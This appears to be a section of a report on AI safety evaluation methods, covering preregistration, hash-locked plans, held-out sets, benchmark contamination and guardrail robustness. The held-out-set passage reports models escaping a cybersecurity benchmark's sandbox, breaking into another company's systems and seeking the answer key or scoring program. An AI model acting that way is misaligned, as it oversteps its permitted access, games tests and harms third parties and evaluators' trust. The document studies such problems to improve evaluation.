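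Most of the false findings did not appear with the next model released (17 of 23 for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries). In a smaller test that Thomas and colleagues had preregistered, 6 of 7 did not appear. When they built a real effect into the diary data, measuring with the next model detected it about as often as measuring again with the same model.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks. In 44 of the 184 usable results from the whole diary task (24%), the model chose the later day at least 53% of the time. A model choosing at random would do so in 100 trials about 31% of the time, so many of the 44 findings were probably luck. If false findings on one model had no bearing on the next, about 76% of them would disappear, and 73% did.

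The peer reviews are better evidence that a search can find a real quirk of one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but labelled 11% to 13% as AI-written when given them in batches of ten, under all three batch settings. Rerunning the same prompt on the same model would therefore probably have confirmed the false finding. The next models to complete those tests labelled none of the reviews as AI-written.

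Whether a result should carry over to other models depends on the claim. A result that appears on only one model is weak support for a claim about language models in general. But a jailbreak that works on only one model is still a flaw in that model. To check a claim about a single model, an evaluator needs to test that model on new requests.

### What outsiders can learn from a system card

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, examined recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little information about why the developers had chosen the benchmarks they reported or whether they had run others. The paper points out that developers could make their systems look better by omitting poor results or choosing the most flattering metric, but it doesn't claim to know that any of these developers did so. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical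 and biological evaluations, also lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with model reports.

There is some evidence on the other side, since developers do publish unfavourable results, such as the regression on hateful images that OpenAI reported for Astra. Readers can also compare a developer's successive system cards and ask why an evaluation has disappeared. The reason may be harmless, for example that every new model scores close to 100%.

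Readers can't see how many results a developer had to choose from. Suppose a developer calculates 20 metrics for a new model that is no safer than the old one. About ten will improve by luck. A system card with only those ten would show progress on every line, and every number in it would be accurate. It would look like the card of a developer that calculated ten metrics and really improved on all of them. Better reporting formats don't solve this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes one, acknowledges that its format covers only what can be derived from the published record, and warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation. To tell the two cards apart, an outsider would need the developer's log of every evaluation it ran on every version of the model, including the prompts and graders it tried and dropped.

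### When the choice makes little difference

One could reasonably object that choices made after seeing results matter only when the results are close. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle both images and text, recommends treating large gaps and consistent failures as stronger evidence than narrow wins.

An experiment in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) partly supports this. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight versions of the grading instructions. Instructions that put accuracy first changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 26.9% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only half a point because most of the changes cancelled out. Rerunning the default grading unchanged altered 21.2% of outcomes. Most of the instability was in near-ties. A rerun changed the outcome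 43% of the time when the default grader had no preference, but only about 5% of the time when its preference was strong.

However, the two models were so close that the instructions decided which one came out ahead. The overall score ranged from 49.4 to 53.9, where 50 means the models are level. Three identical runs of the default grader also ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28, because several other models had nearly the same score.

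Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, derive a condition under which a ranking is safe from such choices. A new grader, answer key or threshold moves each model's score by some amount. If one model's lead is larger than the two movements added together, the order can't reverse. In the running example, the new model leads by 3.2 points, so it would stay ahead as long as no reasonable grader moves either model's rate by more than 1.5 points. (The lead could still be due to chance in the choice of requests, which is a separate problem.)

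Rankings often stay the same under larger shifts than this, because a lenient grader tends to lower every model's rate. Zhang's twelve sets of instructions moved harm rates by up to 24.2 points, but the order of the six models mostly held. The average agreement between rankings corresponds to fewer than one reversal among the fifteen pairs of models. But if a developer claims that its model's rate is below a threshold such as 5%, a lenient grader can make the claim look true when it isn't, even if the grader was just as lenient towards the predecessor.

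Evaluators can use a specification curve to check how much their choices affect the result. They list every combination of choices they consider defensible, calculate the result for each, and plot the results from lowest to highest, marking which choices produced each one. If nearly all the results show an effect in the same direction and of roughly the same size, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choices. If the results differ, the marks help show which choice is responsible.

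*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies this to the question of whether models behave less safely inside a scaffold (the software that turns a model into an agent) than when prompted directly. The main curve combines three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of handling unreadable answers, which gives 18 specifications and 54 comparisons between a scaffold and direct prompting. A change in how the researchers calculated uncertainty made 13 more of these comparisons statistically significant. Eleven of the 13 indicated lower safety under a multi-agent scaffold or under ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The other two indicated higher safety under ReAct. The verdict on ReAct could therefore differ between specifications, which anyone who saw only one would have missed.

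A specification curve can also mislead. The 54 comparisons reuse the same answers, so agreement among 50 of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate experiments. The curve also gives a poor specification the same weight as a good one. When two graders give success rates of 96.0% and 2.7%, at least one is badly wrong, and the evaluator should compare both with human judgments before including either in a curve.

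Researchers choose which specifications to list, and someone could make a weak result look solid by adding many close variations of the one analysis that favours it. Thomas and colleagues think robustness checks of this kind do not protect adequately against p-hacking. Vaccaro is more favourable, but asks researchers to define the whole set in advance and report every result. Before sending the first request, the developer in the running example could list three graders, two cut-offs and two rules for failed runs, and name one of the twelve combinations as primary.

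## Writing and locking an evaluation plan

Even if the developer named one of those twelve combinations in advance, it could still choose which version of the model to test and when to stop. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether it made the list before or after seeing the answers. The developer can settle the remaining choices by writing a full plan, and can partly address the doubt about timing by locking the plan, which means giving outsiders a way to check that it existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since.

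### What goes into a plan

A plan is specific enough if two analysts who have never spoken to each other would calculate the same number from the same raw answers and reach the same verdict. For the running example, it could look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new model complies with harmful requests less often than its predecessor, for requests like those in the developer's pool |
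| Primary metrics | The difference between the two compliance rates, with the refusal rate on 500 harmless requests as co-primary |
| Item set | 500 requests, 50 from each subject area, drawn at random from a dated version of the pool |
| Model versions | The exact identifier of each model, with the safety filters that users get |
| Prompts | The full text of the system message, word for word |
| Budget | One run per request, with a stated limit on the length of the answer and on time |
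| Grader | The grading model's version, its instructions and the cut-off of 3 |
| Exclusions | None; repeat a failed run once, then count it as compliance for the new model and refusal for the predecessor |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 500 requests per model, and calculate no rates before then |
| Statistical test | A 95% confidence interval for the difference |
| Decision rule | Call the new model safer only if both primary metrics meet their limits; otherwise report that the test did not show it |
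| Exploratory analysis | The other nine metrics, results by subject area, and anything the developer notices while reading the answers |

The claim comes first because much of the rest depends on it. If the developer wanted to claim a compliance rate below 5%, it could leave out the predecessor, but it would need a grader that agrees closely with human judgment, because the grader's leniency would no longer cancel out in a comparison between the two models.

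A model's everyday name is rarely precise enough for an evaluation plan. In a template for preregistering experiments on AI agents, Vaccaro asks for the exact version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4". Researchers who use the model through an API should also record the date of access, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Dong Zhang (2026) also checked the model during the run in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, a test of whether models can work out invented laws of physics. Zhang's software compared the model identifier returned with every answer to the planned one and aborted the run if they differed.

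Budgets matter most for agents. Vaccaro notes that more tokens, turns or tool calls can change an agent's strategy as well as its performance, so a limit chosen after a few trial runs can favour one model over another.

A plan for automated grading also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Dong Zhang had two models from different companies grade every answer, and committed in advance to a human audit of their disagreements if these exceeded 25% of the answers. Without such a threshold, an evaluator could call for human review only when they disliked the automated grades.

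Exclusion rules can remove a lot of data. In their tests on peer reviews and food diaries, Thomas and colleagues planned to retry each unreadable answer once, drop it if it was still unreadable, and discard a model's results if more than half of its answers were unreadable. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had no usable results on either task. If the researchers had not set the rule in advance, readers could reasonably have wondered whether they excluded the model because its results were inconvenient.

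A plan that lists several graders also needs a rule for combining their results. One of Vaccaro's suggestions is to report the worst one.

### Three ways to preregister

Several proposals adapt preregistration to AI, and they differ mainly in how they treat the runs that come before the lock.

The broadest protocol is *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, which covers a whole project from its goals to the decision about what to do next. The evaluator settles the purpose, chooses and justifies the methods, specifies the analysis and draws up a project plan, then submits all of this to a time-stamped repository before running pilots and collecting the full data. The last step is a report that explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and think the protocol will be most useful to small and medium-sized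 teams without an established procedure.

PREP-Eval leaves an important gap by telling evaluators to explore the full data after collecting them, identify unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan. This is sensible in ordinary data analysis, but it brings back the forking paths (analysis choices that depend on the data) that preregistration is meant to prevent. The protection then depends on how honestly evaluators explain their deviations from the plan and on whether anyone reads the explanations.

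Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried before registration, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it, because the registered prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected result. Researchers must also attest that they haven't started collecting data for the main test. In the running example, the developer would report the four graders it tried and the compliance rate each one gave.

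All of this relies on people telling the truth, and Thomas and colleagues want a guarantee that doesn't. They point out that preregistration protects a clinical trial because the data don't exist when the investigators commit to a plan, whereas anyone can run a released language model before registering a plan. They therefore propose using current models to settle the whole procedure, registering it, and running the real test on the first eligible model released afterwards. The plan must define "eligible" precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies.

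They followed this procedure themselves. They registered their plan on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Most of the previous model's false findings did not appear with Grok 4.20, but new ones did. Grok 4.20 picked the later day in the food diaries 58% of the time under two prompts that had produced no false finding with the previous model. A researcher who waited for the new model and then searched could have reported one of these new false findings, so waiting only helps if the researcher has already committed to one procedure.

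The next-model protocol has a serious limitation for safety evaluation because a model's developer, unlike an outside evaluator, can run the model before its release. The developer also usually has the strongest interest in the result. To be sure that a developer wrote its plan before seeing any results, an overseer would need the plan before the developer trained the model. Even then, a developer that had the test requests could train the model on them.

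### What a lock can prove

The simplest way to lock a plan is to file it with a public registry, such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, which records the date. Alternatively, an outside party, such as an auditor or a government institute, can hold the plan in escrow and keep it confidential until the results are out.

A cryptographic hash lets a developer commit to a plan without showing it to anybody. SHA-256, the most familiar method, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. The developer can publish the string today and the plan in three months. Anyone can then run the plan through SHA-256 and check that the strings match. (If the plan is short or predictable, the developer should add a random passage to it before hashing,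 or outsiders could guess the text and test their guesses.)

A matching hash proves that the text is the same, but it doesn't show when the developer wrote it unless somebody else recorded the hash at the time. Dong Zhang's project shows why an outside record matters. The project keeps its predictions, pass criteria, prompts and grading scripts in a single file with the file's SHA-256 hash at the top, and marks the locked version with a tag in git, a system that records successive versions of files. Whenever anyone submits a change, a script recalculates the hash and rejects the change if the result doesn't match.

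This catches accidental edits, such as a colleague tidying the wording of a criterion. But the project's owner can edit the plan, recalculate the hash and replace the one at the top, and the check will pass. Dong Zhang replies in effect that the git history would show such tampering. It would if it were intact, but an owner can rewrite it, and git takes its dates from the user's own computer. The history is good evidence only if somebody else holds an earlier copy. Dong Zhang's stated aim of making a quiet change of criteria "impossible rather than merely discouraged" is too strong for a lock that its owner controls. Posting the hash on an independent registry on the day of the lock would fix most of this.

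Locking a plan cannot prove that the developer hadn't already run the test. Suppose the developer sends the 500 requests to both models on Monday, tries all twelve ways of calculating the compliance rate and finds one that makes the new model look clearly safer. It registers that one on Tuesday and runs the same requests again on Wednesday. The hash and time stamp are genuine, and the new model will probably look safer again, because most of the luck was in which requests the developer drew, and those haven't changed. Outsiders therefore need evidence from outside the plan. If an outside group runs the evaluation through a company's API, the company's logs may record when the first requests arrived. The best protection when the developer is the evaluator is to have somebody else keep the requests until the plan is locked, which a later section discusses.

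The developer could also lock twelve plans and reveal only the one that worked, which is especially easy with hashes because nobody can read the other eleven. Thomas and colleagues consider the same objection to their own protocol, and note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. A developer that uses hashes or escrow could submit all its plans to one outside party, which would then publish the number it received.

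### The argument for preregistration and the record in medicine

The case for preregistering a safety evaluation has five steps:

1. Competent evaluators could analyse the same answers in many ways, with different results.
2. Evaluators who have seen the results tend to prefer an analysis that supports the conclusion they want, often without noticing.
3. Readers of the finished report can't see how many analyses the evaluators tried, so they can't correct for the selection.
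4. If the evaluators lock a specific plan before they see any results, and somebody compares it with the report, readers can tell which results the evaluators were free to choose afterwards.
5. For an evaluation that informs a release decision, this is worth the cost.

The previous section gave good evidence that different analyses lead to different results and that system cards don't show how many analyses were run. The evidence that evaluators favor convenient analyses comes mostly from other fields. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 replication project in psychology, in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Some of that drop reflects journals' preference for positive findings rather than the researchers' choices. Nobody has measured how prone people are to favoring convenient analyses when they evaluate their own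 company's product, but it would be surprising if they were less prone to it than psychologists.

Medicine has required registration for years, which makes it easier to test whether a locked plan helps. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and investigators had to declare their primary outcome there in advance.

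A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but registration isn't the only other possible explanation. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over those decades, so new treatments had less room to do better. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor a shift from placebos to active comparison treatments accounted for the change. But registration began for everyone at about the same time, so we can't use their data to separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. The study makes it plausible that registration removed many false positives, but we can't work out from it how many.

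*COMPare: a prospective cohort study correcting and monitoring 58 misreported trials in real time* (2019), from a project led by Ben Goldacre, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered or published plans. On average, the trial reports gave 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without saying so. The team sent the journals letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Even in the field with the strictest rules, many investigators departed from their plans, but the team could find these changes only because the plans existed.

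In psychology, the evidence is mixed. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but one of the three papers cited for this, *Preregistration in practice* (2024), by van den Akker and colleagues, found no such difference between 193 preregistered studies and 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power calculation.

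Registration also doesn't prevent a test from being too small. A small test can easily miss a real regression, which suits a developer that hopes to report "no regression". The developer can lock a plan with only 50 requests and follow it exactly. For a claim of no regression, the most important details in the plan are the number of requests and the smallest regression they could detect.

### Objections

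Many of the worst problems turn up unexpectedly while someone is testing for something else, and critics fear that a fixed plan would discourage people from looking. Vaccaro replies that preregistration allows exploration and only asks researchers to label it. Some safety findings also don't depend on a plan. If a tester gets a model to write working instructions for a nerve agent, the model can do it. Such a finding needs checking, but it doesn't need a p-value, because preregistration matters for claims about rates and comparisons. One of Carro and colleagues' six worked examples is a red-teaming project in which testers look for prompts that make GPT-3 produce many false statements. An evaluator can't list such prompts beforehand, but it can specify how many people will search, for how long and with what tools. Readers need to know this if the search finds nothing.

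Elicitation is harder to reconcile with a plan. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have to adjust their prompts and tools to bring out the most a model can do, and prompts that suited the last model may not suit this one. An evaluator that freezes its prompts too early could badly underestimate the model. It can instead commit to tuning on development items for a set number of hours, then freezing the prompts and tools before running the test. Vaccaro gives examples of rules for adapting to pilot results, such as providing 500 more tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switching to harder items if it is above 90%. A developer that hopes to find no danger also has a reason to tune half-heartedly, so the plan should set a minimum effort as well as a maximum. If an unplanned improvement after the freeze reveals a higher capability, the developer should report it and act on it,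 because the planned result is then out of date as an estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

Publishing a plan can also do harm. A list of requests about biological weapons shows readers what the evaluators consider dangerous. If an outside group announces which weakness it will test, the developer can patch that weakness and leave similar ones alone. Hashes and escrow solve most of this, since the evaluator can publish the claim, the metric and the decision rule while keeping the requests sealed. But outsiders can't criticise the sealed part until it's too late to change it, so escrow with a competent reviewer is better than a hash because the reviewer can catch flaws before the plan is locked.

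Most of a safety plan doesn't depend on the model, so the developer can write it once, lock it and apply it to every release, changing only the model's identifier. This helps address another fair complaint from developers, that models change too fast for this kind of paperwork. For research that follows the next-model protocol, Thomas and colleagues calculate a median wait of about ten days for the next release across four companies between August 2025 and May 2026. Based on the release dates they list, the average wait for Anthropic's next model alone would have been about four weeks.

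A more radical objection is that preregistration is pointless when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who find it hard to see the benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Anyone who doubts a result can rerun the experiment with different prompts. A related view is that publishing the code is enough. Vaccaro answers that low cost makes a hidden search easy, and that published code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't show them what came before it. Horton and colleagues have a point when outsiders can rerun the test, but in safety evaluation they often can't, because the model is unreleased, the requests are secret or the safeguards were switched off for the test.

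The most damaging objection is that people write vague plans and then ignore them. COMPare shows that ignoring plans is common even in medicine. Vague plans are easier to prevent, because an overseer could give two analysts the plan and some invented answers and check whether they calculate the same rate. Dealing with ignored plans requires someone whose job is to compare the plan with the report, and a regulator or auditor is a better candidate than a journal editor.

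### Amendments and a second stage

Some problems appear only after a plan is locked. Suppose that, after 200 requests, the developer discovers that its grader marks every answer in French as harmless. Following the plan anyway would produce a number known to be wrong. Vaccaro accepts changes to the plan in such cases if researchers disclose and justify them. Dong Zhang never edits a locked plan, but issues a new version with its own hash and tag and keeps the original on record for the experiments run under it.

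A dated amendment should state what changed, why, and, most importantly, which results the people who made the change had already seen. If nobody has calculated a compliance rate yet, the developer can fix the grader and continue, and the test remains confirmatory. It helps to remove the models' names from the answers while deciding on the fix. If the developer has already seen the rates, it should report them under both the old and the new rule. In the running example, the broken grader might count 42 harmful answers for the new model and 58 for its predecessor, and the repaired one 48 and 59. The gap shrinks from 3.2 to 2.2 percentage points, so readers can see that the repair did not favour the developer.

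A reasonable general rule is to accept late amendments that make it harder to support the claim the author hopes to make, and to require new data for amendments that make it easier. Thomas and colleagues give a small example of good disclosure. They added GPT-5.4 to their study although their registration hadn't listed it among the pilot models, and they explain in a footnote that it came out shortly before they registered and doesn't affect the confirmatory test.

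Evaluators who know little at the start can work in two stages. They explore freely in the first, then lock a plan based on what they found and test it on new data. Suppose the developer has 1,000 harmful requests. It uses 500 to try all ten metrics and several graders, and notices that the harmful answers have become less severe. It then registers average severity as its primary metric and runs the 500 requests it had set aside. A model that is no better than its predecessor has only about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement in the second stage, however many analyses the developer tried in the first.

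Exploring on the first 500 requests leaves fewer for the final test. If the predecessor's true compliance rate was 15% and the new model's is 10%, a comparison on all 1,000 requests would detect the improvement about 92% of the time. A comparison on only the second 500 would detect it about 67% of the time. The developer can reduce this loss by exploring on 200 requests and saving 800, but it can't add the exploratory answers back into the final result, because it used them to form the hypothesis.

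### Guidance and uptake

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to running evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the voluntary guide covers automated benchmarks of language models and agents. It has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. An evaluator that follows this order states its objective before seeing a score, which is a weak form of pre-specification. Outsiders could verify the order only if the evaluator also time-stamped its objective.

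Companies can sign a Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. Carro and colleagues report that the code requires signatories to conduct state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant systemic risks and to draw on independent sources of information when designing them. A company could meet both requirements without showing anyone its plan before the run. Vaccaro wants conferences, journals and funders to press researchers to preregister, for example by asking authors whether they did and, if not, why.

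Preregistration is still rare in AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards*, which gathers public documentation on 635 benchmarks, has a field for a link to a preregistration, and it is empty for all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a preregistration usually belongs to one evaluation that uses a benchmark, not to the benchmark itself. The software that compiles the cards may also have no source for this information. *Evaluation Cards* also reports that the field for whether a benchmark is still maintained is filled in for 0.0% of benchmarks. Many benchmarks are certainly maintained, but that field is filled in only when somebody volunteers the information.

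The project's figures on ordinary settings are more informative. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 93.9% had no recorded temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) and 95.6% had no recorded limit on answer length. Both the developer and an outside group had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outside groups had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers had filled in none. Even if these developers had locked a plan, a reader often couldn't have checked whether they followed it.

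## What a held-out set protects against

A locked plan fixes how the developer will analyse the 500 answers, but it doesn't keep the 500 requests out of the model's training data. If the new model has learned to refuse 200 of them and complies with one in ten of the rest, the developer will measure a compliance rate of about 6% instead of 10%. Testing on more requests doesn't help if the same share has leaked, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

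The usual defence is a held-out set, which the developer does not use for any training, tuning or selection. How well it works depends on what could make the score misleading and on how much the held-out items differ from the ones the developer worked with.

### Which threats secrecy stops

| Threat | How it could arise in a safety evaluation | Does keeping the items secret stop it? |
|---|---|---|
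| Contamination | The requests, or close copies, are in the model's training data | Yes |
| Adaptive overfitting | The developer keeps adjusting its filter to improve the score on the same 500 requests | Only if the scores stay secret too |
| Training on the same kind of item | The developer trains the model to refuse thousands of requests in the same style | No |
| Finding answers during the test | An agent locates the answer key online or in the test environment | Only while the agent can't reach it |
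| Recognising the test | The model refuses because it can tell that this is a test | No |

Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on large parts of the web, where people widely copy public benchmarks. It makes a model look safer than it is on a test of refusals, whereas on a test of dangerous capabilities it makes the model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is, which is the less worrying error.

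Adaptive overfitting can happen without a leak. A developer that tries thirty versions of a filter and keeps whatever improves the score will end up with a filter fitted to the quirks of those 500 requests, even if nobody on the team has read any of them, because the scores alone provide enough information.

Training on the same kind of item as the test contains is often good safety work. If real attackers write requests like the ones in the training data, the model has become safer. But the test score is not evidence of how the model handles other kinds of requests.

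Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide contamination into five types by the remedy each one defeats. They argue that a private test set stops only direct contamination, where the test items enter the training data. A private medical test is still compromised if its questions come from published case reports that the model has read. A forecasting question tests memory if the event happened before the model's training ended. New word problems can follow a template that the model has seen thousands of times. An agent can get the answers during the test.

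Old case reports and known outcomes are mainly a problem for capability tests, where a model may remember the correct answer to each item. For the developer in the running example, familiar templates are a bigger risk.

Models have already acquired answers during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into another company's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said that the breach had reached an answer key, while independent investigators found that the models had been seeking the scoring program. In both accounts, the same runs obtained answers by another route. We can't infer from one incident how often this happens, but keeping a test set off the web isn't enough to protect it from a model that can obtain answers during the test.

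Readers can rarely check which of these threats a developer has dealt with. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders assess 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports against the five types. Only 5% of the documents fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. These figures are rough because the coders often disagreed about how to classify a document.

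### How leaks come to light

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 real software problems, and concluded that it was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems with high failure rates, but it still amounts to at least 82 of the 500 problems.

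Leaks and flawed tests make each other worse. If a test accepts only the original programmer's fix, a model that has memorized the leaked fix will pass where a model that works out a different correct fix fails.

Outsiders can't search a company's training data, so they have to rely on indirect signs of contamination. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and found 13.8% of them there together with their answers. They also asked six models to fill in a missing word or a missing wrong option, and from the results counted an average of 72.5% of the questions as contaminated. But a model may never have trained on a page that a search engine finds, and it can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. When Reddy and Karmakar had 100 other questions paraphrased,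 average accuracy fell by five points, but GPT-4o's rose by nine. With so few questions, chance could explain much of either change. Preventing contamination by keeping test items secret is far easier than proving it afterwards.

### Degrees of being held out

Secret items can still be very similar to the ones the developer worked with. If the developer in the running example tuned a filter on 500 requests from its pool, it could test the filter on any of the following, from the least demanding to the most:

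1. other requests drawn at random from the same pool
2. newly written requests that follow the same instructions to the writers
3. a new family of tasks, such as long conversations instead of single questions
4. a new kind of failure, such as an agent deleting files without permission

Good results further down the list support broader claims. Items created after the model finished training can belong at any of these levels. The model can't have trained on them, but a new request can follow the same template as an older one.

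Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, give an example of the least demanding test. Companies often train an open model further for a special purpose, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Han and Takahashi propose a patch to restore that tendency to refuse. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and subtract the average internal activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones. They scale the difference to length 1 to get a "safety direction" v, then add λv(vᵀW) to each chosen weight matrix W of the retrained model, where λ sets the strength of the patch.

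The researchers used 15 public benchmarks. They calculated the direction from about 60% of each benchmark's prompts and used the other 40% for scoring. Across eight variants of a small Llama model, the main version of the patch raised the average safety score on the scoring prompts from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100. No prompt was in both sets, but both sets came from the same benchmarks, so Han and Takahashi describe the gains as evidence of "within-suite generalization, not out-of-suite robustness".

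A random split is an especially easy test when a benchmark contains near-identical prompts. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of the 15 benchmarks, are near-identical to others in the set. Under a 60:40 split, if a scoring prompt has one near-copy, there is about a 60% chance that the copy was used to calculate the direction. With two near-copies, the chance that at least one was used is 84%. The patch has little capacity to memorise individual prompts, but its direction could reflect AdvBench's style rather than harmfulness in general.

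Han and Takahashi could get a harder test from the same data by calculating the direction on 14 benchmarks and scoring the patch on the fifteenth. Their results suggest that the choice of prompts matters. When they replaced the harmless prompts with general instructions from another dataset, the patch's effect on one model's overall score changed from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5.

### Comparing public and private halves

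A random split should also make the two halves equally hard, apart from chance, so if evaluators publish one half and keep the other private, a gap between a model's scores on the two may indicate a leak.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) split 1,000 tasks for agents that use software tools into a public half and a private half. Of the 20 models tested on both halves, only one did better on the private tasks. The public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points.

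For a model that passes 70% of the tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 2.9 points, so chance would rarely produce a 9.6-point gap for a model chosen in advance. But this was the largest of 20 gaps, and all 20 depend on the same split. If the public half happened to be easier, nearly every model would do better on it. The average gap was between five and six points, and an unlucky split could account for much of it.

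An easier public half doesn't directly explain why OpenAI's models had an average gap of 8.4 points and Anthropic's had 4.8. But models from one company tend to fail on the same tasks, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Bandi and colleagues call the pattern an "audit signal rather than evidence of contamination", which seems right. A useful baseline would be the gap for models that finished training before the public half was published. If newer models had clearly larger gaps, exposure to the published tasks would be a more likely explanation.

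### What a re-test means for comparisons and thresholds

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to see whether the old scores would hold up. They collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored clearly lower on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

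Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder than the old ones. If years of competition had led researchers to overfit to the old test set, the newest models should have lost much of their lead on the new photographs, but they kept it.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested language models on GSM1k, a new set of human-written problems meant to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular maths benchmark. Some model families did markedly worse on the new problems, while many of the strongest models showed little sign of a drop. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop further, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

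In the running example, the new model complied with 8.4% of the old requests and its predecessor with 11.6%. A re-test that followed the ImageNet pattern might give 14% and 17%. The new model would still look safer, but a claim that its rate is below 10% would have been wrong. If only the new model had trained on requests like the old ones, the re-test might give 14% and 12%, and the claim that the new model is safer would be wrong as well.

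A heavily reused test set is therefore more useful for comparing models than for supporting a threshold claim, if the models had similar exposure to it. Most of the ImageNet models had trained on the same photographs. Companies train language models on different and mostly undisclosed data, so the uneven drops on GSM1k are a more relevant warning for them than the ImageNet results.

### Filters and models that react to style

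Guardrail models are filters that decide whether a request is harmful before it reaches the main model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

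Young names training on the public prompts as a possible cause, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in style. Most of the public ones openly ask for something harmful, while many of the new ones hide the purpose behind a business or research setting. In one example, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the company's vendor database. A filter that sees only this message can't verify the claim. Young's team also wrote the new prompts in styles it expected to succeed. In addition, a sample of 145 has a margin of error of up to about eight percentage points.

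The public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts. More than a third of its prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones, so a filter that lets almost everything through will do much better on the public set. The published figures imply that ShieldGemma-9B caught about a third of the harmful public prompts and between 24% and 32% of the harmful new ones. Most of its reported 27.8-point gap therefore comes from the different share of harmless prompts. That difference doesn't explain the result for Qwen3Guard-8B, which caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

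Young would need to test Qwen3Guard-8B on new prompts written in the old style to tell whether it had memorised particular prompts or learned their style. If it caught 90% of the new prompts, it would have learned the style. If it caught only a third, memorisation would be the better explanation.

Young also proposes making generalisation, rather than overall accuracy, the primary metric for guardrails. Accuracy on new prompts, reported separately for harmful and harmless ones, would be a better measure of generalisation than the gap alone, because a filter that classifies prompts at random has no gap.

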